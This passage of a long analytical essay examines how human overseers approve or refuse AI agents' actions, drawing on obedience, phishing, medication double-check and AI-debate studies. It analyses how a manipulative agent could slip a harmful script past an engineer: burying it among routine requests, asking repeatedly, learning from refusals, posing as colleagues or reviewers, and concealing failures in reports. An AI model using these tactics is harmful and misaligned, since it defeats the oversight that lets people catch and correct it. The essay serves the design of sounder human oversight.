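| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
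| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Relevant information in disguise | 20% | 33.3% |

Averaged over all 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when alone and 85% of the time when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but their own figures show better results in ten, equal results in four and worse results in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a percentage by about nine points, and the two worse results are weak evidence that supervision hurt.

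The overall improvement is probably real, but a good part of it came from the agent. The researchers had first tested six agents without supervision and chosen Operator because it did best. It avoided 11 of the designs by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five, which are the last five in the table. On the 11 designs the agent could handle, people supervising it avoided the manipulation 98% of the time, compared with 90% when working alone. On the five where the agent left the decision to the human, the figures were 54% and 33%. People did better with the agent there too, but they still let the manipulation through nearly half the time.

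Some of the gain came from participants stopping the agent more readily. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they had never noticed. That may be a sensible policy, but every website contained a dark pattern, so the experiment couldn't show how often the same people would have stopped the agent on a page without one.

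Watching the agent also narrowed what people looked at, an effect Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Several admitted looking only at the product the agent picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone, a difference small enough to be chance. The interviews are more convincing, and they suggest that if the engineer follows the agent's summary line by line, she will check the tables it mentions and overlook the one it left out.

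### Automation bias and approval fatigue

A gatekeeper can approve something harmful without being deceived. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An engineer with this bias may read an AI agent's script, doubt one line and approve it anyway because the agent is usually right. Another cause is approval fatigue, where she has answered so many requests that she doesn't read as far as the doubtful line. The remedies differ, because evidence that the agent makes mistakes might help with automation bias but won't do much for someone who has stopped reading.

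Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents gradually makes people worse at it. Agents produce plans, logs and code faster than anyone can review them, so people look for shortcuts. For example, experienced developers have assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct because it passed its tests. People also do less of the work themselves, so they lose some of the skill needed to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because operators of highly automated systems are least prepared to step in when they are most needed.

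Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Companies commonly train models on human feedback, so the engineer's careless approvals could teach the next version of an agent that its bad actions were acceptable, which would cause harm beyond her own database.

Their position paper draws together studies of other kinds of automation, research on chatbots and developers' accounts of their own work. It makes a good case that attention and skill will decline, but it doesn't measure how fast they decline in people who approve an agent's actions, or how many harmful actions get through as a result.

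Anthropic's figures for Claude Code come closer to measuring the result. Users approved 97% of ordinary permission prompts, and testers approved about 86% of the planted dangerous commands. The testers were taking part in a study and would not have had to repair the systems, so people with more to lose may check more carefully. But the approval rate for dangerous commands would have to fall very far for such prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

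Careful people can easily end up like this. If the engineer receives 100 prompts a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, and spends 30 seconds checking each, she spends 50 minutes a day on checks and meets a harmful prompt about once in 100 working days. That is about 83 hours of checking for each harmful prompt, so skimming will look like a good decision for months.

### Giving way or not looking

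A gatekeeper may see a reason to refuse but give way under pressure, or may approve without paying attention and never notice the reason. The approval log looks the same in both cases, but the current evidence shows inattention much more often.

The web-page experiment tested both sorts of manipulation. People working alone avoided the false deadline, the shaming, the interruptions and the claims about other people's choices 96% of the time on average. They avoided the five designs at the bottom of the table, which mostly hid something or passed for normal practice, only 33% of the time. But a countdown on an invented shopping site puts much less pressure on people than a professor insisting that the experiment must continue, or an agent that answers every objection. In the GitHub case, the pressure was stronger and came from an AI, and neither of the two people known to have faced it gave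 in.

But researchers have tested inattention in conditions fairly close to the engineer's job, and have hardly tested pressure from an AI in such conditions. The evidence that pressure works comes mainly from studies in which human experimenters or doctors applied it, and the evidence that AI can persuade comes mainly from studies of people with little to protect. Inattention may rank ahead of pressure partly because it is easier to study. An experiment could plant dangerous commands, as Anthropic did, and have the agent argue for half of them whenever someone refused.

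An agent trying to get a harmful script approved would have little reason to argue with gatekeepers who weren't reading. It could just place the script among 50 routine ones. Only someone like Demir, who had looked at the code, would need persuading. Persuasion therefore matters more as gatekeepers pay more attention. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent can persuade half of the people who refuse to change their minds. If 14% of gatekeepers notice the danger and refuse at first, as in Anthropic's test, the agent's arguments raise wrongful approvals from 86% to 93%. If better screens and fewer prompts got 90% of them to notice, the same arguments would raise wrongful approvals from 10% to 55%. An employer that improved only attention would still cut wrongful approvals from 93% to 55%, but most of the remaining ones would come from people who had noticed the danger and then been persuaded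 to approve the script.

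## Where the cases agree, where they differ and what carries over to AI

Pressing 30 switches, fetching a drug and handing over a key are too different for an average of their compliance rates to be meaningful, but we can still compare the direction of each effect. The table shows how compliance changed when each factor was present. It counts a factor as tested only if the researchers compared people with more and less of it. For example, all of Milgram's participants who followed orders raised the shocks in small steps, so his experiments can't show whether small steps matter.

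| Factor | Milgram | Later shock experiments | Hospitals | Social engineering | AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being alone | Not tested | Not tested | Raised (with two other changes) | Not tested | Not tested |
| A colleague who refuses | Lowered (two colleagues) | No clear effect (one colleague) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Authorities who disagree | Lowered | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
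| Requester in the room | Raised | Raised | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claimed authority or status | No clear effect | No clear effect (professor or robot) | Raised (correlation) | No clear effect | Not tested |
| Small steps | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Raised (as did other strategies) |
| Knowledge of the subject | Not tested | Not tested | Lowered (with two other changes) | Lowered (correlation) | No clear effect |
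| Nearness of the harm | Lowered | Lowered | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cost of refusing | Raised (conditions sorted afterwards) | Not tested | Not tested | No clear effect | Not tested |
| Prior warning | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Lowered | Lowered |

Thirty of the 50 cells are marked "not tested", and no factor has a result in every column. Some of the gaps are surprising. One open question Miller lists about Milgram's work is what would happen if participants could think about the task and discuss it with others beforehand, instead of facing it alone and without warning. Small steps are a standard explanation of obedience, but researchers have rarely tested their effect separately. The callers at Twente asked people to click a link, enter their employee number, save a file and run it, and said they had already helped three others that morning. Every call followed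 the same script, so Bullée and colleagues couldn't tell whether the steps or the mention of three others made any difference.

The shock experiments agree on the effects of nearness and presence, but they share most of their procedure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Some support comes from the Dutch psychologists Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers, who in the 1980s had participants make stressful remarks to someone taking a test for a job. This task is closer to office work than giving electric shocks is. Miller groups their work with earlier studies in which both the obedience rates and the influence of the situation were comparable to Milgram's, which is a good sign that the effects don't depend on the shock machine.

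### Three conflicts between the cases

Milgram's experimenter lost much of his influence when he left the building, yet Dr Smith got nearly every nurse to comply by telephone, partly because telephoned orders were ordinary on the wards. Dr Smith also said he would arrive in about ten minutes, so a nurse who refused would soon have had to explain herself to him in person, whereas the experimenter had gone away and left a telephone number. An AI agent never arrives in person, but the engineer's manager may come by in the morning to ask why the clean-up hasn't run. If people mainly dread explaining a refusal face to face, the agent's physical absence won't protect the engineer much.

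Fear of being found out can't explain all obedience, however. Simply Psychology describes a 1974 study by Leonard Bickman in which people obeyed a uniformed guard more than a civilian, and it made no difference whether anyone was watching them.

In the Twente tests, visitors got the most compliance, callers less and emails the least. This could fit the idea that distance helps people resist, but each test asked for something different, and people may guard personal details more carefully than office keys.

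Milgram's and Burger's results on refusing colleagues differ by too much to be chance. Milgram's two refusers lowered obedience by 55 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 38 to 72. The interval for Burger's single refuser lies entirely outside that range, so something in the procedures must explain the difference. Burger's result is the exception, since Miller points out that Meeus and Raaijmakers, and Solomon Asch in his conformity experiments, also found that seeing someone defy the pressure had a powerful effect. The engineer's employer can expect a colleague's refusal to help in general, but shouldn't count on a single early refusal.

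The third conflict concerns authority, which dominates the theory but made no clear difference in the small Twente test, where visitors claimed it. Van der Kleij, van 't Hoff—De Goede and colleagues (2023), in *Social engineering and the disclosure of personal identifiable information*, measured what 2,426 people actually disclosed and also found no effect of authority. Making people feel that they owed a favour (reciprocation) did increase disclosure. In a year-long study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies, phishing emails that appealed to helpfulness worked best, and those that relied on authority or urgency worked less well. The researchers' guess is that employees have seen the authority and urgency tricks too often (Help Net Security, *What keeps phishing training from fading over time*, 2025).

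Most of these findings, like Milgram's results for appointed and self-appointed peers, fit a distinction between authority that an institution has visibly granted and authority that a stranger merely claims. Bickman's guard fits less well, because wearing a uniform is only a way of claiming authority. Perhaps people take a uniform as a sign that someone has already checked the wearer's authority.

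The agent may not need to claim any rank if it has spent the week fixing the engineer's failing tests, because it has already done her plenty of favours. Nobody knows whether people feel indebted to software as they do to a person, but this would be easy to test.

### How an AI requester differs from a human one

The engineer outranks the agent, whereas the nurses and Milgram's volunteers took instructions from someone above them. Her rank should protect her against obedience in the narrow sense of following a superior's orders. But the employees at Twente had no duty to obey their visitors, and most of those who hadn't been warned still handed over their keys. None of the requesters in the obedience or social-engineering studies formally worked under the person they were asking, so those studies can't show how much protection rank adds.

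The agent may also have more information about the database than the engineer does. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which people agreed with an AI's decision more often if they saw it before forming their own. They add that experts rely on AI too much when the work is slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer uses a coding agent in an unfamiliar programming language. Agents also sometimes write reports that conceal their failures. The engineer therefore has reason to defer to the agent but can't easily tell which of its claims are accurate.

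An agent can create accounts that pose as the satisfied colleagues a human caller could only mention, as the agent on GitHub did. Milgram's results suggest that extra accounts urging approval would add little. An agent could do more damage by posing as a reviewer, because a rule requiring two approvals gives much less protection if the agent controls one of the accounts.

The harm in Milgram's experiments was immediate and, in most versions, audible. The loss of the engineer's deleted records might go unnoticed until a customer asks for an old invoice three months later. None of the studies varied the delay between a decision and its harm. It seems reasonable to expect delay to have the same effect as distance, since in both cases the harm doesn't happen in front of the person deciding.

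Finally, most of the agent's requests will be sound, and this may be the biggest difference of all. In Milgram's laboratory, a participant who felt that he should stop was right to stop. The engineer's suspicions will usually be wrong, even if she is quite good at her job. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that something looks odd to her in 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the sound ones. Then

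share of odd-looking requests that are harmful = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%

More than 98% of the requests that worry the overseer would turn out to be fine, and she would learn from each one to worry less. The older studies couldn't produce this effect because every request in them was bad, so they may overstate how alert someone in her position would be after six months.

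### Twenty attempts

Milgram's experimenter had one session with each participant, and Dr Smith made one call to each nurse. An agent can ask again tomorrow. Suppose it has a 5% chance of a wrongful approval each time it asks, and that no attempt affects any other. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 64%

The 5% is invented. The assumption that the attempts are independent matters even more, because the answer could be almost anything without it.

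| How the attempts are related | At least one success in 20 |
|---|---|
| The engineer's first answer settles all later ones | 5% |
| Her chance of approving halves after every refusal | 10% |
| Half of engineers approve 1% of the time and half 9% | 52% on average |
| Independent, 5% each time | 64% |
| Her chance of approving rises by one point after every refusal | 96% |

In the second row, the engineer grows warier with each attempt. In the last row, she gets worn down, or the agent learns from her objections. In the middle row, where nobody learns, the engineers' average chance of giving in is still 5%, but the agent wastes most of its attempts on the ones who almost never give in.

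Which row is most realistic probably depends on whether the attempts look like the same request. Burger's prods all repeated the same demand within a few minutes. They worked less and less often, though partly because only stubborn people were left. Phishing emails arrive weeks apart with different stories, so people who resist one have little reason to be warier of the next. In the Californian trial, "each month, a new set of users is failing", co-author Ariana Mirian told KPBS (2025).

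The overall failure rate in that trial is close to what independent attempts would produce, but only by coincidence. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity training programs don't prevent employees from falling for phishing scams* reports that 10% of employees clicked in the first month. Eight independent attempts at that rate would catch 1 − 0.9^8 = 57% of people, and the trial caught 56%. However, later emails caught more people on average, and the failures were somewhat concentrated in the same people. According to SC Magazine UK's *Research*, nearly 10% failed three or more times, compared with about 7% if everyone had been equally vulnerable, and one person fell for every test. Such differences between people would only slightly reduce an agent's chance of eventually succeeding.

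People do learn from being caught. Help Net Security reports that around seven in ten employees who failed once in the year-long study did not fail again, though many of them might not have fallen for later emails anyway. But that learning may come too late for the engineer's company, since her first failure could delete the database.

Adapting to the overseer can matter more than the number of attempts. If each request worked as often as the best email in the Californian trial, which fooled 30.8% of recipients, an agent would have a 1 − 0.692^3 = 67% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. That is slightly more than it would have with 20 attempts at 5% each. The agent would first have to learn what works on the overseer, but any explanation she gives for refusing would help it do so.

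The agent's chance of success also changes if it can choose whom to ask. In the company in the middle row of the table, half of the engineers approve 1% of the time and half approve 9% of the time. If the agent can ask only one engineer, it gets at least one approval in 20 attempts 52% of the time on average. If it asks 20 different engineers once each, ten of each kind, its chance is 1 − (0.99^10 × 0.91^10) = 65%. Differences between engineers therefore protect the company only when the agent can't move on to another engineer.

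### Which factors carry over

Factors that concern the overseer and her surroundings should carry over more easily than those that concern the requester. For instance, a customer's name on the screen can make the engineer hesitate regardless of whether a person or a program wrote the script. But she may react quite differently to pestering from software than to pestering from a professor. The grades below are judgements about the direction of each effect, not its size.

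| Factor | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness of the harm | Likely | A randomised experiment confirmed Milgram's result, and the effect depends on the victim rather than on who is asking |
| A colleague who refuses | Likely | Several experiments found it, but one early refusal may be too weak |
| Authorities who disagree | Likely | It applies to her human managers as it did to Milgram's experimenters, though only 20 people took part |
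| Knowledge of the subject | Likely | She can't spot an error in code she doesn't understand, whoever wrote it |
| Prior warning | Likely, for a short time | Warnings lowered compliance with both human callers and AI persuaders |
| Being alone | Uncertain | The nurses who could consult colleagues also knew the drug |
| Claimed authority | Uncertain | Claims alone often fail, but her manager can grant the agent real authority |
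| Small steps | Uncertain | They worked for an AI seeking signatures, but so did quite different strategies |
| Cost of refusing | Uncertain | She may not mind offending software, but she may mind delaying her manager |
| Requester in the room | Unlikely | The agent is never in the room, and remote requests are normal in her job |

The grade for knowledge relies more on common sense than on data. Van der Kleij and colleagues found that people who knew more about information security disclosed less overall, but their knowledge did not measurably weaken the effect of the favour. An engineer who knows the database well may therefore catch more of the agent's errors but still be as open to its favours as anyone else.

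Warnings might last longer if they came from the people at risk and set a limit in advance. In one of Milgram's versions, the learner said before the session that he would take part only if he could leave when he wanted. Sixteen of 40 participants obeyed to the end, compared with 25 in the baseline, but the effect was not statistically significant in the regression by Haslam and colleagues (p = 0.109). The equivalent for the engineer would be a customer's written condition that nobody deletes their records without asking them. It would give her a specific reason to refuse and, unlike a general warning about manipulative AI, would still be there to read when the script arrived.

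## Second opinions: another person or an opposing AI

Milgram's participants were far more likely to refuse when their colleagues did, and the nurses who turned down the Valium order could ask other nurses about it. Researchers arranged that support in both experiments, and the engineer's employer could arrange something similar by adding a second reviewer or having another AI system argue against the agent. Either would slow the work and block some sound scripts, so the employer needs to know how much protection each would add.

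### What one ally can do

Some of the best evidence on allies comes from Asch (1955), *Opinions and Social Pressure*, which seated a student among six to eight others who were secretly working for the experimenter. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was obvious, but in 12 of the 18 rounds the others all gave the same wrong one. The 123 students agreed with them 36.8% of the time in those rounds, whereas people under no pressure get such lines wrong less than 1% of the time. *The power of social influence* cites a lower average of 25% across 44 strict replications, so the effect is real but probably smaller than Asch found.

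With one truthful partner in the room, students made only a quarter as many errors. Errors fell about as far, to 9%, when Asch told one of the actors to pick a line that was further off than the majority's. Students apparently found it hard to be the only one who disagreed. A colleague with a poor objection to the script may therefore still make it easier for the engineer to raise a good one. He might also make her more likely to reject a sound script, but Asch's error rates can't show whether this happens, because they come only from rounds in which the majority was wrong.

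In one version of the experiment, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. Before he switched, 18 of 27 students never gave in to the majority. Afterwards, the students gave in about as often as those who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner instead left for an appointment. If this carries over to AI oversight, an agent that talks a second reviewer out of an objection would do more damage than one that waits until the reviewer has left.

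Students also erred more often as the number of opponents grew. They were wrong 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but the rate rose little beyond that. So an ally may not help the engineer much while she is dealing only with the agent. He would help more once her manager and two teammates have said they want the script to run, or once the agent has invented teammates who want the same.

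### Sincere and appointed dissenters

The employer can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but it can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against every script. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as a sincere dissenter. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. A third person either agreed, argued for a high award out of conviction, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made the same arguments word for word, so any difference in their effect had to come from what participants believed about the person arguing.

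Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of this kind, the devil's advocate mostly prompted people to find more support for the view they already held. In their own experiment, they counted and rated the solutions people came up with, and sincere dissent did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate they tried, including one who was known to believe what he had been told to argue. That is surprising, because this advocate differed from a sincere dissenter only in having been assigned the role. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that devil's advocates do worse because people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

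These experiments measured how people thought about a problem, and nobody in them had to stop anything. Asch's mistaken dissenter suggests that even a weak objection makes it easier to disagree. An appointed critic could therefore help an engineer who already has doubts but do little to raise doubts in one who has none. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared two forms of appointed dissent in 25 groups working on a planning task. Some groups had a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which the group develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions. The devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer. Every group had some form of appointed dissent, so the comparison can't show that either is better than none.

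A simple solution is to choose a second reviewer who wouldn't need to pretend, such as the head of customer support, whose team will hear from customers if their records disappear.

### A second check is not a second signature

Adding a reviewer helps only if he does some checking of his own. In an independent check, he decides without knowing the first person's decision or the reasons for it. With a countersignature, he sees that the engineer has approved the script, perhaps reads her note, and adds his name. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, gives a hospital example of how easily an independent check turns into a countersignature. A nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" has told her colleague what he is supposed to find.

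Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, explain how to avoid this when the task is to count pills. The second person counts them without knowing the first count, writes the number down, and only then compares the two. They add that the check can't be fully independent when the task is just to compare two pieces of information, because the checker has to read both. This suggests asking the second reviewer to work out how many records the script would delete, and from which customers, instead of asking whether the engineer's figure looks right.

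Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that each of two gatekeepers wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests, and that a script runs only if both approve it. Then

share of harmful requests that get through = share the first approves × share of those the second also approves

If two reviewers each wrongly approve 10% of the requests they should reject, and their errors are independent, both will approve 1% of those requests (0.10 × 0.10). If the second reviewer approves half of what the first wrongly approved, the rate is 5% (0.10 × 0.50), so adding the second reviewer halves the errors instead of cutting them by 90%.

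The second gatekeeper also refuses some sound requests. In the table, each gatekeeper is assumed to wrongly refuse 10% of them, and in the last row the second is assumed to repeat half of the first's wrongful refusals as well. As before, 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests approved (of 10) | Sound requests refused (of 990) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | 1 | 99 | 2.56 |
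| Two, independent | 0.1 | 188 | 3.20 |
| Two, second repeats half of the first's errors | 0.5 | 149 | 2.68 |

The independent pair prevents 0.9 wrongful approvals and makes 89 more wrongful refusals, or about 99 for each wrongful approval it prevents. In the earlier example, making a single gatekeeper stricter added about 210 wrongful refusals for each wrongful approval prevented. This ratio is lower for the independent pair because it tells harmful requests from sound ones more accurately, as its higher d′ indicates. The dependent pair is barely more accurate than one person, although the company pays for two.

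The company could avoid most of the extra refusals by checking a request further when the two opinions differ, instead of refusing it. In the independent case, only about 10 sound requests would then get two refusals, but about 180 of the 1,000 requests would need a further check. That may be too many for routine work, though not for scripts that delete data.

To find out whether the gatekeepers are independent, the company has to give both of them the same planted harmful scripts and count how many get past both. Scoring each one separately isn't enough. In the last row, the second gatekeeper would approve 10% of harmful requests overall, just as an independent reviewer would, if he approved half of those the first one missed and about 6% of those she caught.

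### What hospitals found

Hospitals have required two nurses to check certain medicines for decades, but the nurses mostly don't check independently. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses and described the procedure step by step. The nurses checked independently for 36 of them, or 1.0%. For 92.5%, they did a primed check, in which one nurse shares information that may influence what the other finds. The remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none.

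Double-checks made no clear difference to errors where the policy required them. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher. Since almost all of the checks were primed, this is fairly good evidence that primed checks don't help much. It isn't evidence about independent checks, because there were only 43 across all 5,140 doses. That was too few to analyse separately, so the researchers pooled them with the rest.

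The results were more encouraging for medicines where a second check was optional. Nurses asked for one in 416 of 1,577 cases, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. They may have asked when they were unsure, which is when a colleague is most useful. But nobody assigned the checks at random, and nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, so some of the difference may come from the circumstances rather than the check. The engineer should at least be able to call in a second reviewer whenever she has doubts, though this wouldn't protect her from an agent that has removed those doubts.

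Other studies don't settle the matter. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found 13 studies. Three were of good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* objects that almost half of the 13 measured only whether staff did the checks. This objection is fair, so the review shows a lack of evidence more than a lack of effect. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. Its researchers doubted that the difference was clinically important.

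ISMP cites detection rates of up to 95%, which would cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%, half the 1% in the calculation above. But 95% is the top of a wide range. It comes from studies of dispensing errors and of errors that researchers planted in medication carts and sample orders, while a study of drug errors in anaesthesia found 58%.

How much a second person helps seems to depend heavily on the kind of error. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, planted two errors in a simulated emergency. ISMP reports that double-checking raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, and of a wrong dose from 9% to 33%. The dose figures come from 7 of 21 pairs of nurses against 2 of 22, so the difference could be chance, but two-thirds of the pairs who double-checked missed the wrong dose. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that a nurse can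 find the wrong vial by comparing labels, but has to use her own knowledge to see that a prescribed dose is too high. Likewise, a second engineer would probably notice that a script names a different table from the one in the request, but is less likely to notice that the request itself was a bad idea.

### When the second person defers to the first

Two people who talk can also make each other worse at checking. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, some second nurses falsely reassured a first nurse who had raised concerns, according to Westbrook and colleagues. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, list juniors' reluctance to question a senior nurse's work among the likely reasons that checks fail, along with interruptions and a lack of free colleagues. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors had already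 happened when the nurses reached the double-check, and the double-check caught none of them. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

Routine also weakens second checks. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, describes how a rule requiring two signatures led to primed checks that were "performative at best". One nurse said of a dose that hadn't changed for three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An engineer who countersigns a weekly clean-up script will probably reason the same way the week the agent changes one line.

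The biggest problem with using a second reviewer against a manipulative agent is that two people can make the same mistake even if they never speak to each other. ISMP separates errors that arise at random in one person's head, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors that come from the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second person rarely repeats the first kind but can easily repeat the second. A persuasive false explanation from the agent is the second kind, because it misleads everyone who reads it. Two reviewers who both rely on the agent's summary therefore can't reach the 1% figure. The second reviewer should start from the script and the database, and record his own answer before reading what the agent wrote about them, if he reads it at all.

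### Two AI advisers before a human judge

An opposing AI could also supply the dissent. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI advisers argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides which is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The engineer alone with her agent is in something like a consultancy, but she would be judging a debate if the company added a second AI to argue against each script.

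In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate did better in experiments from 2023 and 2024, especially when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in these later experiments were less accurate under consultancy than under debate, and that many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. The models in those experiments were much weaker than current ones.

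Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the advisers and had sources to cite. The judges could ask questions over three rounds. The last two rows of the table combine counts that the paper gives separately.

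| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser, overall | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| One adviser, arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the falsehood | 61% | 37% |

Debate helped people answer correctly, while a single adviser made little difference overall. But that overall result depends on the adviser being wrong half the time, and an agent that maintains a database is probably honest about nearly all of its scripts. On these numbers, a single adviser who is honest more than about 70% of the time leads to more correct answers than a debate does, because a debate always includes someone arguing for the wrong side.

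Whether the engineer should want a debate therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the same rates applied to her, and debate were equally accurate for harmful and sound scripts, it would cut wrongful approvals from about 63% of harmful scripts to 30%, and raise wrongful refusals from 16% of sound scripts to 30%. With one harmful script in 100, debate is worth using only if a wrongful approval does more damage than about 40 wrongful refusals. The true rates for engineers and scripts will differ, but an AI that must always object will always make some sound scripts look bad. The company should probably reserve debate for scripts that can do lasting damage.

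The newest large experiment points the same way, but it is weaker evidence than its headline result suggests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy lowered it from 51.25% to 48.75%. The judges in the debate condition happened to start below chance, so they had more room to improve. They finished about 9 points more accurate than the consultancy judges, but the percentages imply only about 92 judges in debate and 80 in consultancy, and with groups that small, a 9-point gap could easily be chance.

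Both experiments assigned the debaters a side, which makes the opposing AI a kind of devil's advocate, but it apparently still helped. Perhaps assigned opposition helps when it gives the judge new facts, but not when the judge mainly needs the example of someone who really disagrees. If so, an opposing AI could tell the engineer that two customers used the old records last week, but it might not give her much courage when her manager is waiting.

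### More judges, and copies of the same judge

Carro and colleagues also studied groups of people who had each read a debate. When the researchers combined each group's votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Most of that gain came from the debate, because individual judges in the pooled data were already right 61.3% of the time after reading it. Discussing the case afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Like the limited medical evidence, this favours separate decisions over discussion. It also suggests that two reviewers who disagree should go back to the facts instead of trying to persuade each other.

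A company might use AI judges to save the second reviewer's salary. In the same paper, panels of copies of one model did poorly. The researchers gave some copies a true background belief and others a false one, and had them discuss each debate. In panels of three, when only one judge was right, that judge gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time. When only one judge was wrong, that judge switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and going from three judges to seven didn't reliably help. Discussion did raise accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models, but those judges also had different invented personalities, so it isn't clear that the mix of models was the reason.

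Debate also needs a judge who can follow it. The small model Gemma-3-4b was right 72.3% of the time before reading the debates and 47.5% afterwards, while the stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found that debate helped AI judges only when the debaters could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could. So the debaters have to know more than the judge, but their arguments can't be so hard to follow that she ends up choosing by style. An engineer may not need a debate to review code she wrote herself, and she may not be able to judge one about a system she has never seen.

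A debate also can't bring out a fact that neither adviser knows. If both AI systems have read the same outdated documentation, which lists a table as unused, the opponent will have to object to the script for some other reason. The engineer could then hear a lively argument about the script's running time and approve deleting records that customers still need.

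## Rules for the post: refusal, verification, delay and practice

Even with good second opinions, the engineer still has to decide whether to press "approve". Her employer decides what happens if she doesn't, which claims she has to check first, how long she can take, what her screen shows and how often she practises. Most of these rules would be easy to introduce, but researchers have tested few of them on people who approve an AI agent's actions.

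### Refusing without an argument

Suppose any script the engineer hasn't approved by the end of the next day expires. She can refuse without giving the agent a reason, and her manager can't hold it against her. If people often go along to avoid a scene, as Russell and Künstler argue, these rules should help, because they let her refuse without causing one.

In the simulation that Violato and colleagues ran, every student realised that the doctor was endangering the patient, yet 21 of 59 never challenged him directly. Those 21 seem to have hoped that hints would be enough. On average, each of them made a suggestion or asked a question four times and read the patient's oxygen level aloud five times. The students who did challenge him averaged three times for each, partly because their sessions were shorter.

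Hinting failed because the doctor could carry on without the student's agreement. If the doctor had needed that agreement before each attempt, many of the 21 students might have protected the patient just by withholding it. Nobody has run that version of the experiment, but the maintainer on GitHub was in a similar position, and the malicious code stayed out of the project while people argued about it.

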